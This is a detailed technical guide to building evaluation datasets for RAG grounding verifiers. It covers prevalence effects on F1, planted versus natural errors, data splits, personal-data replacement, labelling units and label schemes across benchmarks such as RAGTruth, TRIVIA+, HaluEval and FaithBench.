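The paper's conclusion that all the detectors get sharply worse on long contexts is too strong, because F1 falls when prevalence falls, even if a detector's error rates stay the same. The published totals for the plain Claude judge imply a detection rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of about 29%. At those rates, its F1 would be about 0.73 at the short contexts' prevalence and 0.64 at the long contexts' prevalence, a fall of 0.09, which is the same as the fall in the table. So the judge may not have got worse, assuming that the test records have roughly the same prevalence as the whole dataset.

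The same calculation explains less than half of the fall for the fine-tuned Mistral model and for SelfCheckGPT with Claude, which each lost more than 0.2. Both probably do perform worse as length increases. Mistral's training may be partly responsible, since the researchers left out the longest 16% of the training examples.

Some verifiers run out of memory on long contexts. Chen and colleagues also tried ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal attention patterns, on a graphics processor with 95 gigabytes of memory. Depending on the size of the underlying model, 14% or 22% of TRIVIA+'s test responses didn't fit. A team that tested ReDeEP only on RAGTruth's short passages wouldn't find this problem before deployment.

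It is hard to predict whether longer contexts will lead to more errors. Vectara found that models generally made more errors when summarizing longer articles, and Niu and colleagues found the same for news summaries but not for their other two tasks. In TRIVIA+, responses based on the longest contexts have the fewest errors, perhaps because DROP combines short paragraphs with difficult questions. A builder should therefore include the full range of context lengths that the system handles and report the error rate for each length band, along with the verifier's detection rate, false alarm rate and F1.

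### Responses

The responses should come from the production model, with the same prompt and settings. Including responses from its likely replacement will save work later. Having several models respond to the same inputs, as in RAGTruth, lets annotators read each context once and judge all the responses together, and it makes comparisons between models fair.

The gap in error rates between GPT-4 and weaker models is also wide within a single task. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which analyses most of RAGTruth's question-answering responses, gives error rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. In TRIVIA+, the rate is 18% for an unnamed commercial model and more than 40% for both Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7B.

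How often a model adds unsupported content also depends on the task, and the pattern differs between models. In RAGTruth, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B both added it to most of their business descriptions (93% and 84%), but in news summaries Mistral did so 65% of the time and Llama 22%. Models also differ in the kind of error they make. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used FaithBench, a dataset with summaries from ten models. Its annotators separated harmless additions, which are true but absent from the article, from plain errors and questionable cases. The ranking of the ten models changed depending on which kind the researchers counted.

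The prompt also affects errors. Vectara instructs models not to infer anything and limits summaries to 20% of the article's length. Niu and colleagues found that longer responses contain more unsupported phrases, so a prompt that permits long summaries would probably produce more errors per summary. A dataset built with a simple research prompt can't measure how often a product with its own carefully written instructions makes mistakes.

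### How responses go out of date

Llama-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both released in 2023, generated 6,857 of RAGTruth's 7,664 unsupported responses (89%). A detection rate on RAGTruth therefore mostly measures how well a verifier catches mistakes by models that few companies would choose today. Researchers still rely on the dataset. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (September 2026) reports tests of a new detector on the same responses. Newer datasets can also contain responses from older models. TRIVIA+ appeared in July 2026 with responses from models released in 2024 or earlier.

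Testing on summaries from older models can overstate a verifier's accuracy. Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM-1.0, an early verifier from Vectara, and its balanced accuracy was 79% on summaries by models from before ChatGPT but 53%, little better than guessing, on RAGTruth's newer summaries. GPT-4o, used as a judge with one of the prompts they tried, scored 80% on the older summaries and 85% on RAGTruth's. The age of the summaries therefore doesn't affect every verifier's results in the same way, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from each score.

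Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026, Vectara's leaderboard listed error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four, and Gemini 4 Argon's 12.1% was well above the 7.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team that replaces its model with a newer one therefore can't predict whether the prevalence of errors will rise or fall.

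These figures come from Vectara's commercial detection model rather than from people. The leaderboard counts a summary as an error if the detector scores it below 0.5, so the rates combine the summarizing models' mistakes with the detector's. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, found that an open version of the detector had balanced accuracies between 53% and 77% on whole summaries from four datasets. The lowest figure is for FaithBench, whose builders picked articles on which this detector and others disagreed. The leaderboard is decent evidence that new models still make unsupported statements, but I wouldn't use 12.1% as the prevalence in a calculation about Gemini 4 Argon.

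The inputs go out of date along with the responses. Vectara's original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, and by late 2025 the leading models' scores were bunched near the top. Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens (perhaps 24,000 words), on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Error rates rose considerably, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

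### Duplicates and personal data

Logs contain many near-identical questions, and labelling the same one 50 times wastes money. Sorodoc and colleagues removed near-duplicates from GaRAGe with a model that converts sentences into numbers and compares them. With logged questions, the builder should record how many copies each remaining question represents. If 300 of 1,000 users ask how to reset a password and the dataset keeps one of those questions, an unweighted error rate will underweight the system's most common task. Two records with the same question but different contexts or responses aren't duplicates, since their labels can differ.

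Logs also contain personal data, often more in the retrieved context than in the question. A customer may type only "where is my order?", and the retriever fetches a name, an address and a purchase history. GaRAGe's annotators rejected questions that requested sensitive information, but if a company's system mainly answers questions about customer accounts, the company can't discard every record about a person.

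Replacing personal details is usually better than deleting them, but the replacements have to match across the whole record. Suppose the context describes two customers, Ana Silva and Maria Costa, and the response attributes Silva's refund to Costa. If software replaces both names with "[NAME]", the error can no longer be detected. If it replaces the names in the context but not in the response, a correct response will look unsupported. Giving each person one invented name throughout the record avoids both problems. Account numbers and dates also need consistent replacements, and the new dates must preserve the gaps between the original ones. Annotators should judge the record after these replacements, because the verifier will see that version.

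### Keeping related records together

A team uses the calibration set to choose a threshold and the test set to measure the result. If responses based on the same document appear in both, the test will partly measure how well the threshold or prompt suits documents the team has already seen.

The effect can be large when the verifier learns from labelled examples. Tamber and colleagues deliberately gave a judge people's labels for the other nine summaries of the same article when it assessed each summary in FaithBench. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% for the best result without those labels. This design is legitimate for ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, but a team that did the same by accident would wrongly expect 84% on new documents.

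The remedy is to assign each document and all its responses to a single set. Niu and colleagues chose 150 inputs from each of RAGTruth's three tasks and put all six responses to each input in the test set, which gave 2,700 test responses. Chen and colleagues likewise split their training and validation records by context.

Retrieval makes it harder to keep each document in only one set, because one record can contain passages from several documents. If record A shares a document with B, and B shares a different one with C, all three belong in the same set. In a small collection, these links may join nearly every record into one group. The builder can then reserve some documents for the test set and drop any record with passages from both reserved and unreserved documents. Questions that need several documents are dropped more often than others, so the builder should check what kinds of question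 remain.

The verifier's training data also needs to be checked for overlap with the test set. For example, the open version of Vectara's detector was trained partly on RAGTruth's training records, so testing it on those records would overstate its accuracy.

A builder can also reserve one model's responses for testing. *HalluScoring 2026*, a competition on detecting errors in Arabic question answering, has one version of its task in which the test questions are new but the models are the same as in the training data, and another in which both are new. The competition's systems receive no context, but the same split works equally well for grounding. A company that expects to change models can choose its threshold on responses from some models and test it on responses from another, which gives an early indication of whether the threshold will still work after the change.

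## Natural errors and planted errors

A test set with hardly any errors is of little use, because a team can measure a verifier's detection rate only on unsupported claims. A good system produces few of these. If 2% of claims are unsupported, annotators have to check about 5,000 claims to find 100 errors. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts compare 1,161 reviews of machine learning papers with the papers themselves. The experts found 20 errors, a prevalence of 1.7%. Human reviewers made these errors, but looking for a model's errors can be just as slow.

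The alternative is to plant errors. A dataset builder takes a response that the context supports, changes it so that the context no longer supports it, and records the change as the label. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, chose planting because natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different between models and expensive to annotate. They produced more than 42,000 pairs of original and altered texts.

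### Ways to plant an error

The simplest way to plant an error is to edit the response. Qiu and colleagues had language models swap names and places, change numbers and dates, or invent details, at three levels of subtlety. The edits ranged from obvious, such as turning an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian one formed in 1985, to subtle, such as changing a song's run of 29 weeks to 28. Their encyclopedia texts come without a context, so they test a model's knowledge rather than grounding, but the same edits work on a grounded response.

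A builder can also keep the response and change the context. In *LatentAudit*, Yu, Xing and Han (2026) took 400 supported answers from each of two datasets and made three unsupported versions of each by replacing the evidence with one of the following: contradictory evidence, a passage on a similar topic from the wrong source, or only part of the original evidence. Their detector, which reads a model's internal activations, did worst on partial evidence, a weakness that a dataset of contradictions alone would not have revealed. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, it scored contradicted answers as more suspicious than supported ones 99% of the time, but did so for partly supported answers only 86% of the time.

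Another method is to pair a response with the wrong context. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) matched summaries with unrelated documents, which usually leaves the response on a different topic from its context. For questions from DROP, it used a harder version, replacing the right answer with another of the same type from the same passage, such as a different date.

They also added ten irrelevant passages to each supported record and none to the unsupported records, in case a new passage happened to support the response. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the amount of irrelevant text reveals the label. A verifier trained on these records could learn to detect the added passages. A verifier that wasn't trained on them has a harder task on the supported records than on the unsupported ones, which could raise its false alarm rate.

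Finally, a builder can ask a model to write an unsupported answer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the best-known dataset of this kind, *HaluEval*, by giving ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant passage, and telling it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. The prompt described four kinds of mistake: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a bad inference. In one example, the passage gives U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70.

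ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then had to choose the "correct" one. The researchers kept its choice, which was presumably the more convincing of the two. They made 30,000 planted errors this way, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. ChatGPT later judged only 63% of the question-answering examples correctly, although it had written the wrong answers itself.

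HaluEval also contains 5,000 natural ChatGPT responses, and annotators found errors in 19.5% of them. The researchers kept only the questions on which three ChatGPT responses agreed least, so this figure isn't ChatGPT's usual error rate. The annotators used search engines to check the responses, so their labels concern truth rather than grounding.

Some datasets fall between natural and planted. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call them semi-natural because the model makes its own mistakes, but under conditions the builder chose to provoke them. In PsiloQA, for example, models answered questions without the text they needed. Withholding text gives more errors per hour of annotation, but somebody still has to find them, and errors caused by missing text will be overrepresented.

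### A benchmark built by editing correct answers

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful procedures for planting errors. The team made 74,285 new records, half with planted errors, covering code, developer tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia.

1. The researchers start with a real bug report from an open-source project and the fix that its developers accepted. A program rewrites the report as a short request and presents the fix as a coding assistant's answer.
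2. For half of the records, a language model proposes one or more small replacements, giving the original text and the new text for each. It might change a condition, add behaviour nobody requested or invent the name of a function.
3. A program makes the replacements, so it knows exactly which characters are wrong. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, it marks only `set_active_device`, which is an invented name.
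4. The program rejects an edit if the original text appears more than once, if nothing changed, if the edit covers too much of the answer, or if the invented name already occurs in the context. It also rejects giveaway words such as "incorrect". About half of the attempts pass.
5. The program adds definitions of the functions that the answer uses, taken from the project as it stood at the time and from library documentation. Without them, a verifier couldn't distinguish a real function defined in another file from an invented one.

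The researchers then reviewed all 2,038 code records in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, the flagged records went through a second, blind judgment, and the researchers checked them against the original code to settle them. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed errors and dropped the other three, where the supposed error matched the original code. They also tightened the boundaries of 235 marked stretches, relabelled five records as clean and removed 23 records, leaving 2,015. Mistakes that Claude missed may remain, and the other new test records had only automatic checks.

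On the code records, the researchers' small fine-tuned model scored 0.60 on F1 over the marked characters, while the best large model using only a prompt scored 0.22. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it was trained on errors planted by the same procedure. The definition of support was also unfamiliar to the other verifiers, since a bug fix has to contain code that isn't in the project yet, and most of them flagged correct new code. MiniCheck-7B had 100% recall and 50% precision on a test set where half of the answers were wrong, which means it flagged practically everything.

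### Detector scores on both kinds of error

Chen and colleagues tested the same detectors on HaluEval's prompted errors and on the natural errors in RAGTruth's question-answering part and TRIVIA+. The detection rates in the table below are their published recall figures, and the false alarm rates are calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | Measure | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
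|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| | Detection rate | 99% | 70% | 77% |
| | False alarm rate | 0.1% | 9% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| | Detection rate | 87% | 86% | 82% |
| | False alarm rate | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | F1 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| | Detection rate | 86% | 92% | 73% |
| | False alarm rate | 12% | 73% | 23% |

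The fine-tuned detector is nearly perfect on HaluEval and mediocre on the other two. Chen and colleagues conclude that planted errors are easier to detect and make benchmarks misleading. When they mapped the records using a language model's internal representations, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the right ones, whereas the natural errors were mixed in with the supported answers. The fine-tuned detector had probably learned to recognize ChatGPT's deliberate mistakes. It may have used length as one clue, because the prompt allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and many right answers are only a few words long.

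The Claude judge's results fit that conclusion less well. Its F1 falls from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, but its error rates hardly change. The fall comes almost entirely from the difference in how many records contain errors, which is 50% in HaluEval and about 18% in the RAGTruth test set. HaluEval's errors were no easier to detect than RAGTruth's for this judge, which had not been trained on HaluEval.

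HaluEval also has more training examples than TRIVIA+ and much shorter contexts, both of which help a fine-tuned detector. Still, Kovács and colleagues found a similar gap with a single detector trained on both kinds of error. Its F1 for deciding whether an answer contained any error was 0.98 on planted errors in software documentation and 0.82 on natural errors in RAGTruth. The lower prevalence of errors in RAGTruth can explain only a small part of that difference.

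### False alarms from similarity scores

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) studied detectors that measure how similar a response is to its context. Many use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Sinha's main detector combines an embedding comparison with two related scores, and a higher total means a more suspicious response. On each dataset, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the errors, so the false alarm rate shows how well the detector works.

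| Dataset | Source of the errors | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Natural errors from six models | 88% |
| WikiBio | Natural errors in GPT-3's biographies | 50% |

The WikiBio figure rests on only about 20 supported texts, so it is very rough.

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request, so the detector's best and worst results are both on planted errors. Sinha counts HaluEval's errors as real and presents the difference in results as a contrast between synthetic and real errors. The detector's performance depends instead on how far an error strays from the context. An answer taken from another question is usually about something else, whereas "U.S. Highway 70" is about as similar to the passage as "U.S. Highway 60".

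GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, caught 67% of HaluEval's errors with a 7% false alarm rate. Sinha estimates that the embedding detector would flag 78% of the supported answers if its threshold were relaxed to catch 67% of the errors. HaluEval is nearly trivial for Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector but close to impossible for a similarity score, so the difficulty of a planted dataset depends on the detector.

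A threshold calibrated on planted errors may not work on other errors. On the swapped answers, a threshold of 0.474 caught about 95% of the errors with no false alarms. HaluEval's errors scored only 0.332 on average, so the same threshold would probably miss most of them.

### When the label is wrong

The label on a planted error can be wrong if the change leaves the response supported. HaluEval's prompt can cause this because it asks for some answers that are too general. If the passage names U.S. Highway 60, the answer "a U.S. highway" is unhelpful but supported. Removing a passage can also leave the response supported, because another passage may contain the same fact.

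Lin and colleagues, who planted errors in peer reviews, used a language model to discard edits that left a sentence's meaning unchanged. This catches some failed edits, but an edit can change the meaning and still produce a claim that the context supports. For example, if a leaflet lists headache and nausea as side effects and a response mentions only headache, changing "headache" to "nausea" produces a different claim that the leaflet also supports. The check therefore has to compare the edited claim with the context as well as with the original sentence.

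Planted edits fail more often in complicated material. Qiu and colleagues checked samples of their edits by hand and judged about 98% valid in ordinary text. In records of AI agents carrying out tasks, the figure was 92% in English and 84% in Chinese. In one of their subtle agent errors, the agent decides to check an Australian actor's Australian films first, which could pass for a reasonable search strategy.

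The second way is that the "clean" original already contains an error. Emery and colleagues labelled human-written summaries as supported by default, because the writers meant them to be faithful. But people also add details from memory, and about 3% of the claims in GaRAGe's human-written answers lacked support. Kovács and colleagues had a language model write the clean answers for most of their sources other than code, and the model can introduce natural errors before any are planted.

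Labelling mistakes distort both error rates. Suppose a dataset has 100 responses labelled as containing a planted error, but the planting failed in 10 of them, and 100 responses labelled clean, but 5 of them contain an unnoticed error. A perfect verifier would flag 90 of the first group and 5 of the second, so it would appear to have a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. A team might then reject it for a worse verifier that had learned to recognize signs of planting.

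### Where planted errors are useful

Planting is the only practical way to get enough examples of some rare errors. A hospital may see a wrong drug dose once in 50,000 answers. It can't wait for 50 such errors before testing whether its verifier catches them, but a pharmacist could write 50 in a day or two.

Planted errors also work well as known-answer checks. If a verifier passes a summary of the wrong document, it is either broken or connected incorrectly. Builders can also test annotators by hiding planted errors among the claims the annotators label.

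Planted errors are also useful for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something. If a verifier caught 46 of 50 altered dates last month and catches 31 after a change to its prompt, the change probably made the verifier worse, even if altered dates are rare in practice. It helps to include the original responses too, since a verifier that flags everything would catch all 50.

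Planted errors are still not a safe basis for setting a threshold. The detection rate depends on how natural errors score, and Sinha's results show how much those scores can differ from the scores of planted errors. The builder also chooses the prevalence of errors in a planted dataset, so precision on that dataset is almost useless for predicting precision in use.

Lin and colleagues' best detector, trained only on planted errors, had 87% precision on a test set where about half of the reviews contained a planted error. On the 1,161 real reviews, it caught all 20 natural errors but also flagged 252 of the 1,141 clean reviews, so its precision was 7%. Precision fell mostly because errors were much rarer in the real reviews, but the false alarm rate also rose, from about 13% to 22%. One possible reason for that rise is that the planted dataset used only reviews that agreed with the conference's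 overall assessment of the paper, which may have made its clean reviews unusually easy to identify. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without task-specific training, caught 17 of the 20 natural errors with three false alarms.

Training on too many errors can also make a verifier flag too much text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested a detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain an error. Its F1 over the marked words was 0.56 on a dataset where about a third of the words were wrong, but 0.07 on RAGTruth's question-answering responses, where about 4% were wrong.

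A team should therefore choose its threshold on natural responses and report results on planted errors separately. *OptArgus* (2026), which checks mathematical models that language models write for planning and scheduling problems, uses both kinds of test. Each planted error appears alone and is labelled with its exact type, so these tests show what the checker can recognize. The natural test set has 6,292 outputs from 13 models on the same 484 problems. Experts judged each output only as a whole, because one output can contain several tangled errors and labelling the exact type of each would have been slow and unreliable.

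## Deciding what counts as supported and what unit to label

Anyone who builds a grounding dataset has to choose how much text each label covers, as the experts who judged OptArgus's outputs did. The builder also has to decide what annotators should do when support is debatable. Both decisions change a verifier's measured error rates, and therefore where its threshold should be set.

### Words, sentences, claims or whole responses

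| Unit | What annotators do | Verifiers it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Word span | Mark the exact words that lack support | Those that highlight words, score sentences or score whole responses |
| Sentence | Judge each sentence | Those that score sentences or whole responses |
| Extracted claim | Judge each single fact, after a person or program has split up the sentences | Those that score the same list of facts, sentences or whole responses |
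| Whole response | Give one verdict | Only those that score whole responses |

A program can convert marked words into sentence labels, and sentence labels into response labels, but it can't recover finer labels from coarser ones. However, annotators who mark words have to agree on where an error starts and ends. In RAGTruth, pairs of annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

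Products that highlight errors need those spans. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to find the unsupported parts of each response. Of the responses it flagged, 47% contained an error. Only 18% of the text it marked fell inside the annotators' marks, and it found 61% of the text they had marked. Some of this mismatch is disagreement about where an error starts and ends. Even so, a checker this accurate might be tolerable for sending responses to a reviewer but would be nearly useless for underlining mistakes.

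An annotator has to check every statement in a response before labelling it supported, so recording a label for each sentence along the way adds little work. A single label for the whole response saves much time only when the response contains an error, because the annotator can stop at the first one.

Labelling whole sentences is also a problem because one sentence can contain several facts. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary in which some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. One of the sentence's four facts therefore lacks support, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

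Splitting the sentence would isolate the fact about weather, but splitting every sentence adds a lot of labelling work. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words, probably six or seven sentences each, that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Also, if another verifier splits the text differently, its facts have no labels, and the team can compare results only by sentence or response.

It isn't clear that verifiers need to check facts one at a time. *MiniCheck* reports that its models reached high accuracy without splitting text into separate facts. Tamber and colleagues tested verifiers both ways on summaries from four datasets. Checking facts one at a time raised MiniCheck-RBTA's average balanced accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the larger Bespoke-7B's from 73.5% to 71.2%. Reading sentence by sentence can still help with long summaries. Hobbs and Hinson found 15 news summaries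 that their system judged correctly and Reader A, which read each summary whole, did not. In eight of these, the system was right because it isolated a single wrong detail in one sentence.

For most teams, the sentence is a sensible default unit to label. Annotators can judge each sentence in the context of the full response and mark the unsupported words in any that fail.

### Sentences that depend on other sentences

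Some sentences, such as "he was 25 years old", can't be labelled until somebody works out what they refer to. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This is not considered overpopulation." Suppose the source puts the limit at 500 deer for an island and 800 for a mainland reserve. The source supports the sentence if it follows "The island has 400 deer", but contradicts it if it follows "The reserve has 900 deer". On its own, the sentence is neither supported nor contradicted, because nobody can tell what "this" refers to.

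Seo and colleagues showed a language model each statement without its document and discarded those it couldn't classify as checkable, about 42% of their examples. A dataset builder doesn't need to be so strict. The discarded statement "Employees have 52 days to accept" would probably be easy for an annotator to judge alongside an article about one company's offer.

An annotator can usually tell what the sentence means by reading the full response. The alternative is to rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone, as in "A population of 400 deer on the island is not considered overpopulation." Researchers call this decontextualization. A person or model that picks the wrong referent when rewriting can create an error or hide one, so an annotator should compare the rewritten sentence with the original.

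The verifier should also get as much information as the annotators had. If they read the full response but the verifier receives only "This is not considered overpopulation", a wrong verdict may be due to the missing text rather than a weakness in the verifier. Sentences that are unclear even in the full response should have a separate label, so that annotators don't have to guess.

### Label schemes

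The labels "supported" and "unsupported" are enough to calculate a verifier's detection rate and false alarm rate. With finer labels, a team can also see which kinds of error the verifier misses, and can change how it counts borderline cases without relabelling the whole dataset.

RAGTruth's annotators sorted unsupported text into four types, depending on whether it conflicts with the context or has no basis in it, and whether the problem is evident or subtle.

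| Type | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, mostly by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | The law covers "disparaging" trademarks | It covers "disqualified" ones |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe calls for onions | It calls for cooked onions |

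Annotators may struggle to tell evident cases from subtle ones. Niu and colleagues class an invented daily happy hour from 4 pm to 7 pm as subtle, although it is at least as specific as the invented delivery service.

RAGTruth's extra tags are more useful for setting a threshold. The tag for statements that may be true but are absent from the context covers 29% of the marked spans in question answering, but only 8% in news summaries. Another tag, for cases where a model treated an empty field in a business record as "no", covers 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's business descriptions. A team that accepts this reading can use the tag to filter the existing labels, which would remove most of GPT-4's errors on this task but only 13% of Llama-2-7B's.

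TRIVIA+ uses a simpler scheme, labelling each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences are remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", which Chen and colleagues count as supported. Separating contradictions from unmentioned facts showed that one detector, SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model, caught 87% of the contradictions but only 59% of the unmentioned facts. The other detectors showed no clear difference between the two.

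*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added two labels for the grey area between supported and plainly wrong. Text is "benign" if it is absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Text is "questionable" if people might disagree about how to classify it. Clear errors that aren't benign are "unwanted".

On FaithBench's deliberately difficult articles, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries and 44% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's contained unwanted text. If benign and questionable text also counts, the figures rise to 84% and 62%, and the gap between the models grows from 5 to 22 percentage points.

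Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently. In their own dataset, VeriGray, annotators follow a series of questions:

1. Does the sentence state a fact? If not, its label is "no fact".
2. Does the document imply the sentence? If so, the sentence is "explicitly supported" when the document states every part of it in equivalent words, and "implicitly supported" when it takes an inference.
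3. Does the document contradict the sentence? If so, its label is "contradicting".
4. Would the document and outside knowledge together imply the sentence? If so, it is "out-dependent". If not, it is "fabricated".

A sentence is "out-dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it, but the document and outside knowledge together do. For example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary describes this as winning the Masters Tournament. A reader has to know that the winner receives a green jacket. Annotators must cite a reliable web page for such cases, which makes the label easier to defend but slower to assign. If a sentence has two plausible readings with different labels, they record both and label the sentence "ambiguous".

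VeriGray's labels run in order from contradicting to explicitly supported, so a team can choose the cutoff for "supported" that suits its product. Counting out-dependent sentences as unsupported would raise the share of unsupported sentences from about 15% to about 24%.

| Dataset | Counted as supported | Counted as unsupported | A fact that is true but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Unmarked text | All four types | Unsupported, with a tag |
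| TRIVIA+ | Supported, supplementary | Contradicted, not mentioned | Usually not mentioned |
| FaithBench | Consistent, benign | Questionable, unwanted | Benign |
| VeriGray | Explicitly or implicitly supported | Contradicting, fabricated | Out-dependent, and left out of the two-way test |

Researchers sometimes use different rules for what counts as supported, even on the same dataset. Bao and colleagues followed the FaithBench row above and took the worst label that any annotator gave. With these labels, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56% as a detector. Tamber and colleagues dropped the benign and questionable summaries and took the worst label that a majority of annotators gave. GPT-4o then scored 62.5%, with nearly the same prompt and a slightly larger set of summaries.

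### Hard cases and the threshold

Stricter rules for what counts as supported generally raise the score threshold below which a verifier should flag a claim, and more lenient rules lower it. Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 claims. The 100 clear errors score below 0.3, the 840 clearly supported claims score above 0.8, and 60 claims that rely on common knowledge score about 0.6. If the annotation guideline treats those 60 as supported, a threshold of 0.3 separates the classes perfectly, while 0.7 would raise 60 false alarms. If it treats them as unsupported, a threshold of 0.3 catches only 100 of the 160 errors, and the team needs 0.7. Some claims score so high or so low, though, that no reasonable threshold would classify them as the guideline requires.

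**Common knowledge.** Under RAGTruth's strict rule, a fact absent from the context is unsupported, however well known it is. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about particular people, events or dates. In one example, an article about *Toy Story 5* quotes someone called Docter, and the response identifies him as Pixar's chief creative officer. The expected label is "not mentioned". The identification would probably be acceptable under FaithBench's "benign" label.

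Models often accept claims that rely on outside knowledge because they learned the missing fact in training. In Seo and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 accepted 27 of 32 disputed claims of this kind, and 17 when its prompt included nine worked examples. A team with a strict ruling on outside knowledge will therefore need a high threshold for accepting claims, or a prompt that explains the ruling.

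Most guidelines count a claim as supported if it can be reached by arithmetic, such as working out a person's age, or if it must follow from the text. They disagree about conclusions that are only likely. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a council transcript ends with "motion carries" and contains no objection, and a summary describes the vote as unanimous. Seo and colleagues treat this as an over-generalization, but a guideline that accepted anything the text "strongly implied" might allow it.

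A good test is whether the claim could be false even if everything in the context were true. This claim could be, because a councillor might have voted no without speaking. If likely conclusions count as unsupported, the threshold may have to rise to reject claims like this one, which closely resemble the source. If they count as supported, the threshold may have to fall, because verifiers tend to give low scores to supported claims whose wording differs from the source.

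Labelling guidelines should also cover reported speech. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to state as fact what a named source said, but not what an anonymous source said. This may be fine for sports reports, but summaries of political news should probably keep attributions such as "the minister said".

Labelling rules need to say whether a rounded number counts as supported. If a document gives the average American man's weight as 197.9 pounds and a response says "around 198", a strict rule would reject the claim and a lenient one would accept it. Seo and colleagues had 16 disputed claims about numerical precision, of which zero-shot o1 accepted all 16 and MiniCheck-7B accepted 5. Under the strict rule, o1 would miss all 16 errors. Under the lenient rule, MiniCheck-7B would raise 11 false alarms. The choice of rule also affects tuning, since missed errors would call for a higher threshold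 for accepting claims and false alarms for a lower one. A reasonable compromise is to accept correct rounding in general but require exact figures where precision matters, such as drug doses and prices.

**Conflicting passages.** Suppose the retriever in the earlier bank example fetches both the old fee schedule ($10) and the new one ($12). Under *MiniCheck*'s rule, one supporting document is enough, so "$10" is supported. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to consider each passage's date, source and authority, which would make "$10" a contradiction. But a verifier that scores each passage separately and keeps the best score will give "$10" a high score because of the old schedule. Raising the threshold won't help much, so the team needs a verifier that reads the passages together. Ding and colleagues removed documents that contradicted themselves, which avoids the dispute but leaves the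 verifier untested on such documents.

A refusal such as "The documents don't give a date" is a claim about the context, and an annotator can check it by looking for a date. A team can label it supported if there is no date and unsupported if there is one, or leave refusals out. Verifiers may flag correct refusals, and lowering the threshold to pass them could let real errors through, so it is better to identify refusals first and check them separately.

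**Small talk.** Ding and colleagues exclude sentences such as "would you like to learn more?" from their tests because they state no fact. Counting them as supported can make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a verifier raises 90 false alarms on 900 supported claims, a rate of 10%. If the team adds 300 pleasantries and the verifier passes them all, the rate falls to 7.5%, and the team may set the threshold too high. If the verifier flags the pleasantries, the rate rises, which pushes the team towards a lower threshold. Leaving them out is simplest, provided the product doesn't check them either.

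The verifier should follow the same rules as the annotators. When Niu and colleagues tested language models on the business descriptions, they stated in the prompt that an empty field means "unknown" rather than "no". Without that instruction, the test would partly have measured whether the models guessed the rule.

### From sentence labels to a response label

Most datasets label a whole response with the strictest label given to any of its sentences. TRIVIA+ ranks "contradicted" as the strictest label, followed by "not mentioned" and then "supported". Chen and colleagues illustrate this rule with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The context supports the dates and the description of the battle as a turning point, but it gives no casualty figure. The claim of "over 50,000 casualties" is therefore unsupported, and so is the whole answer.

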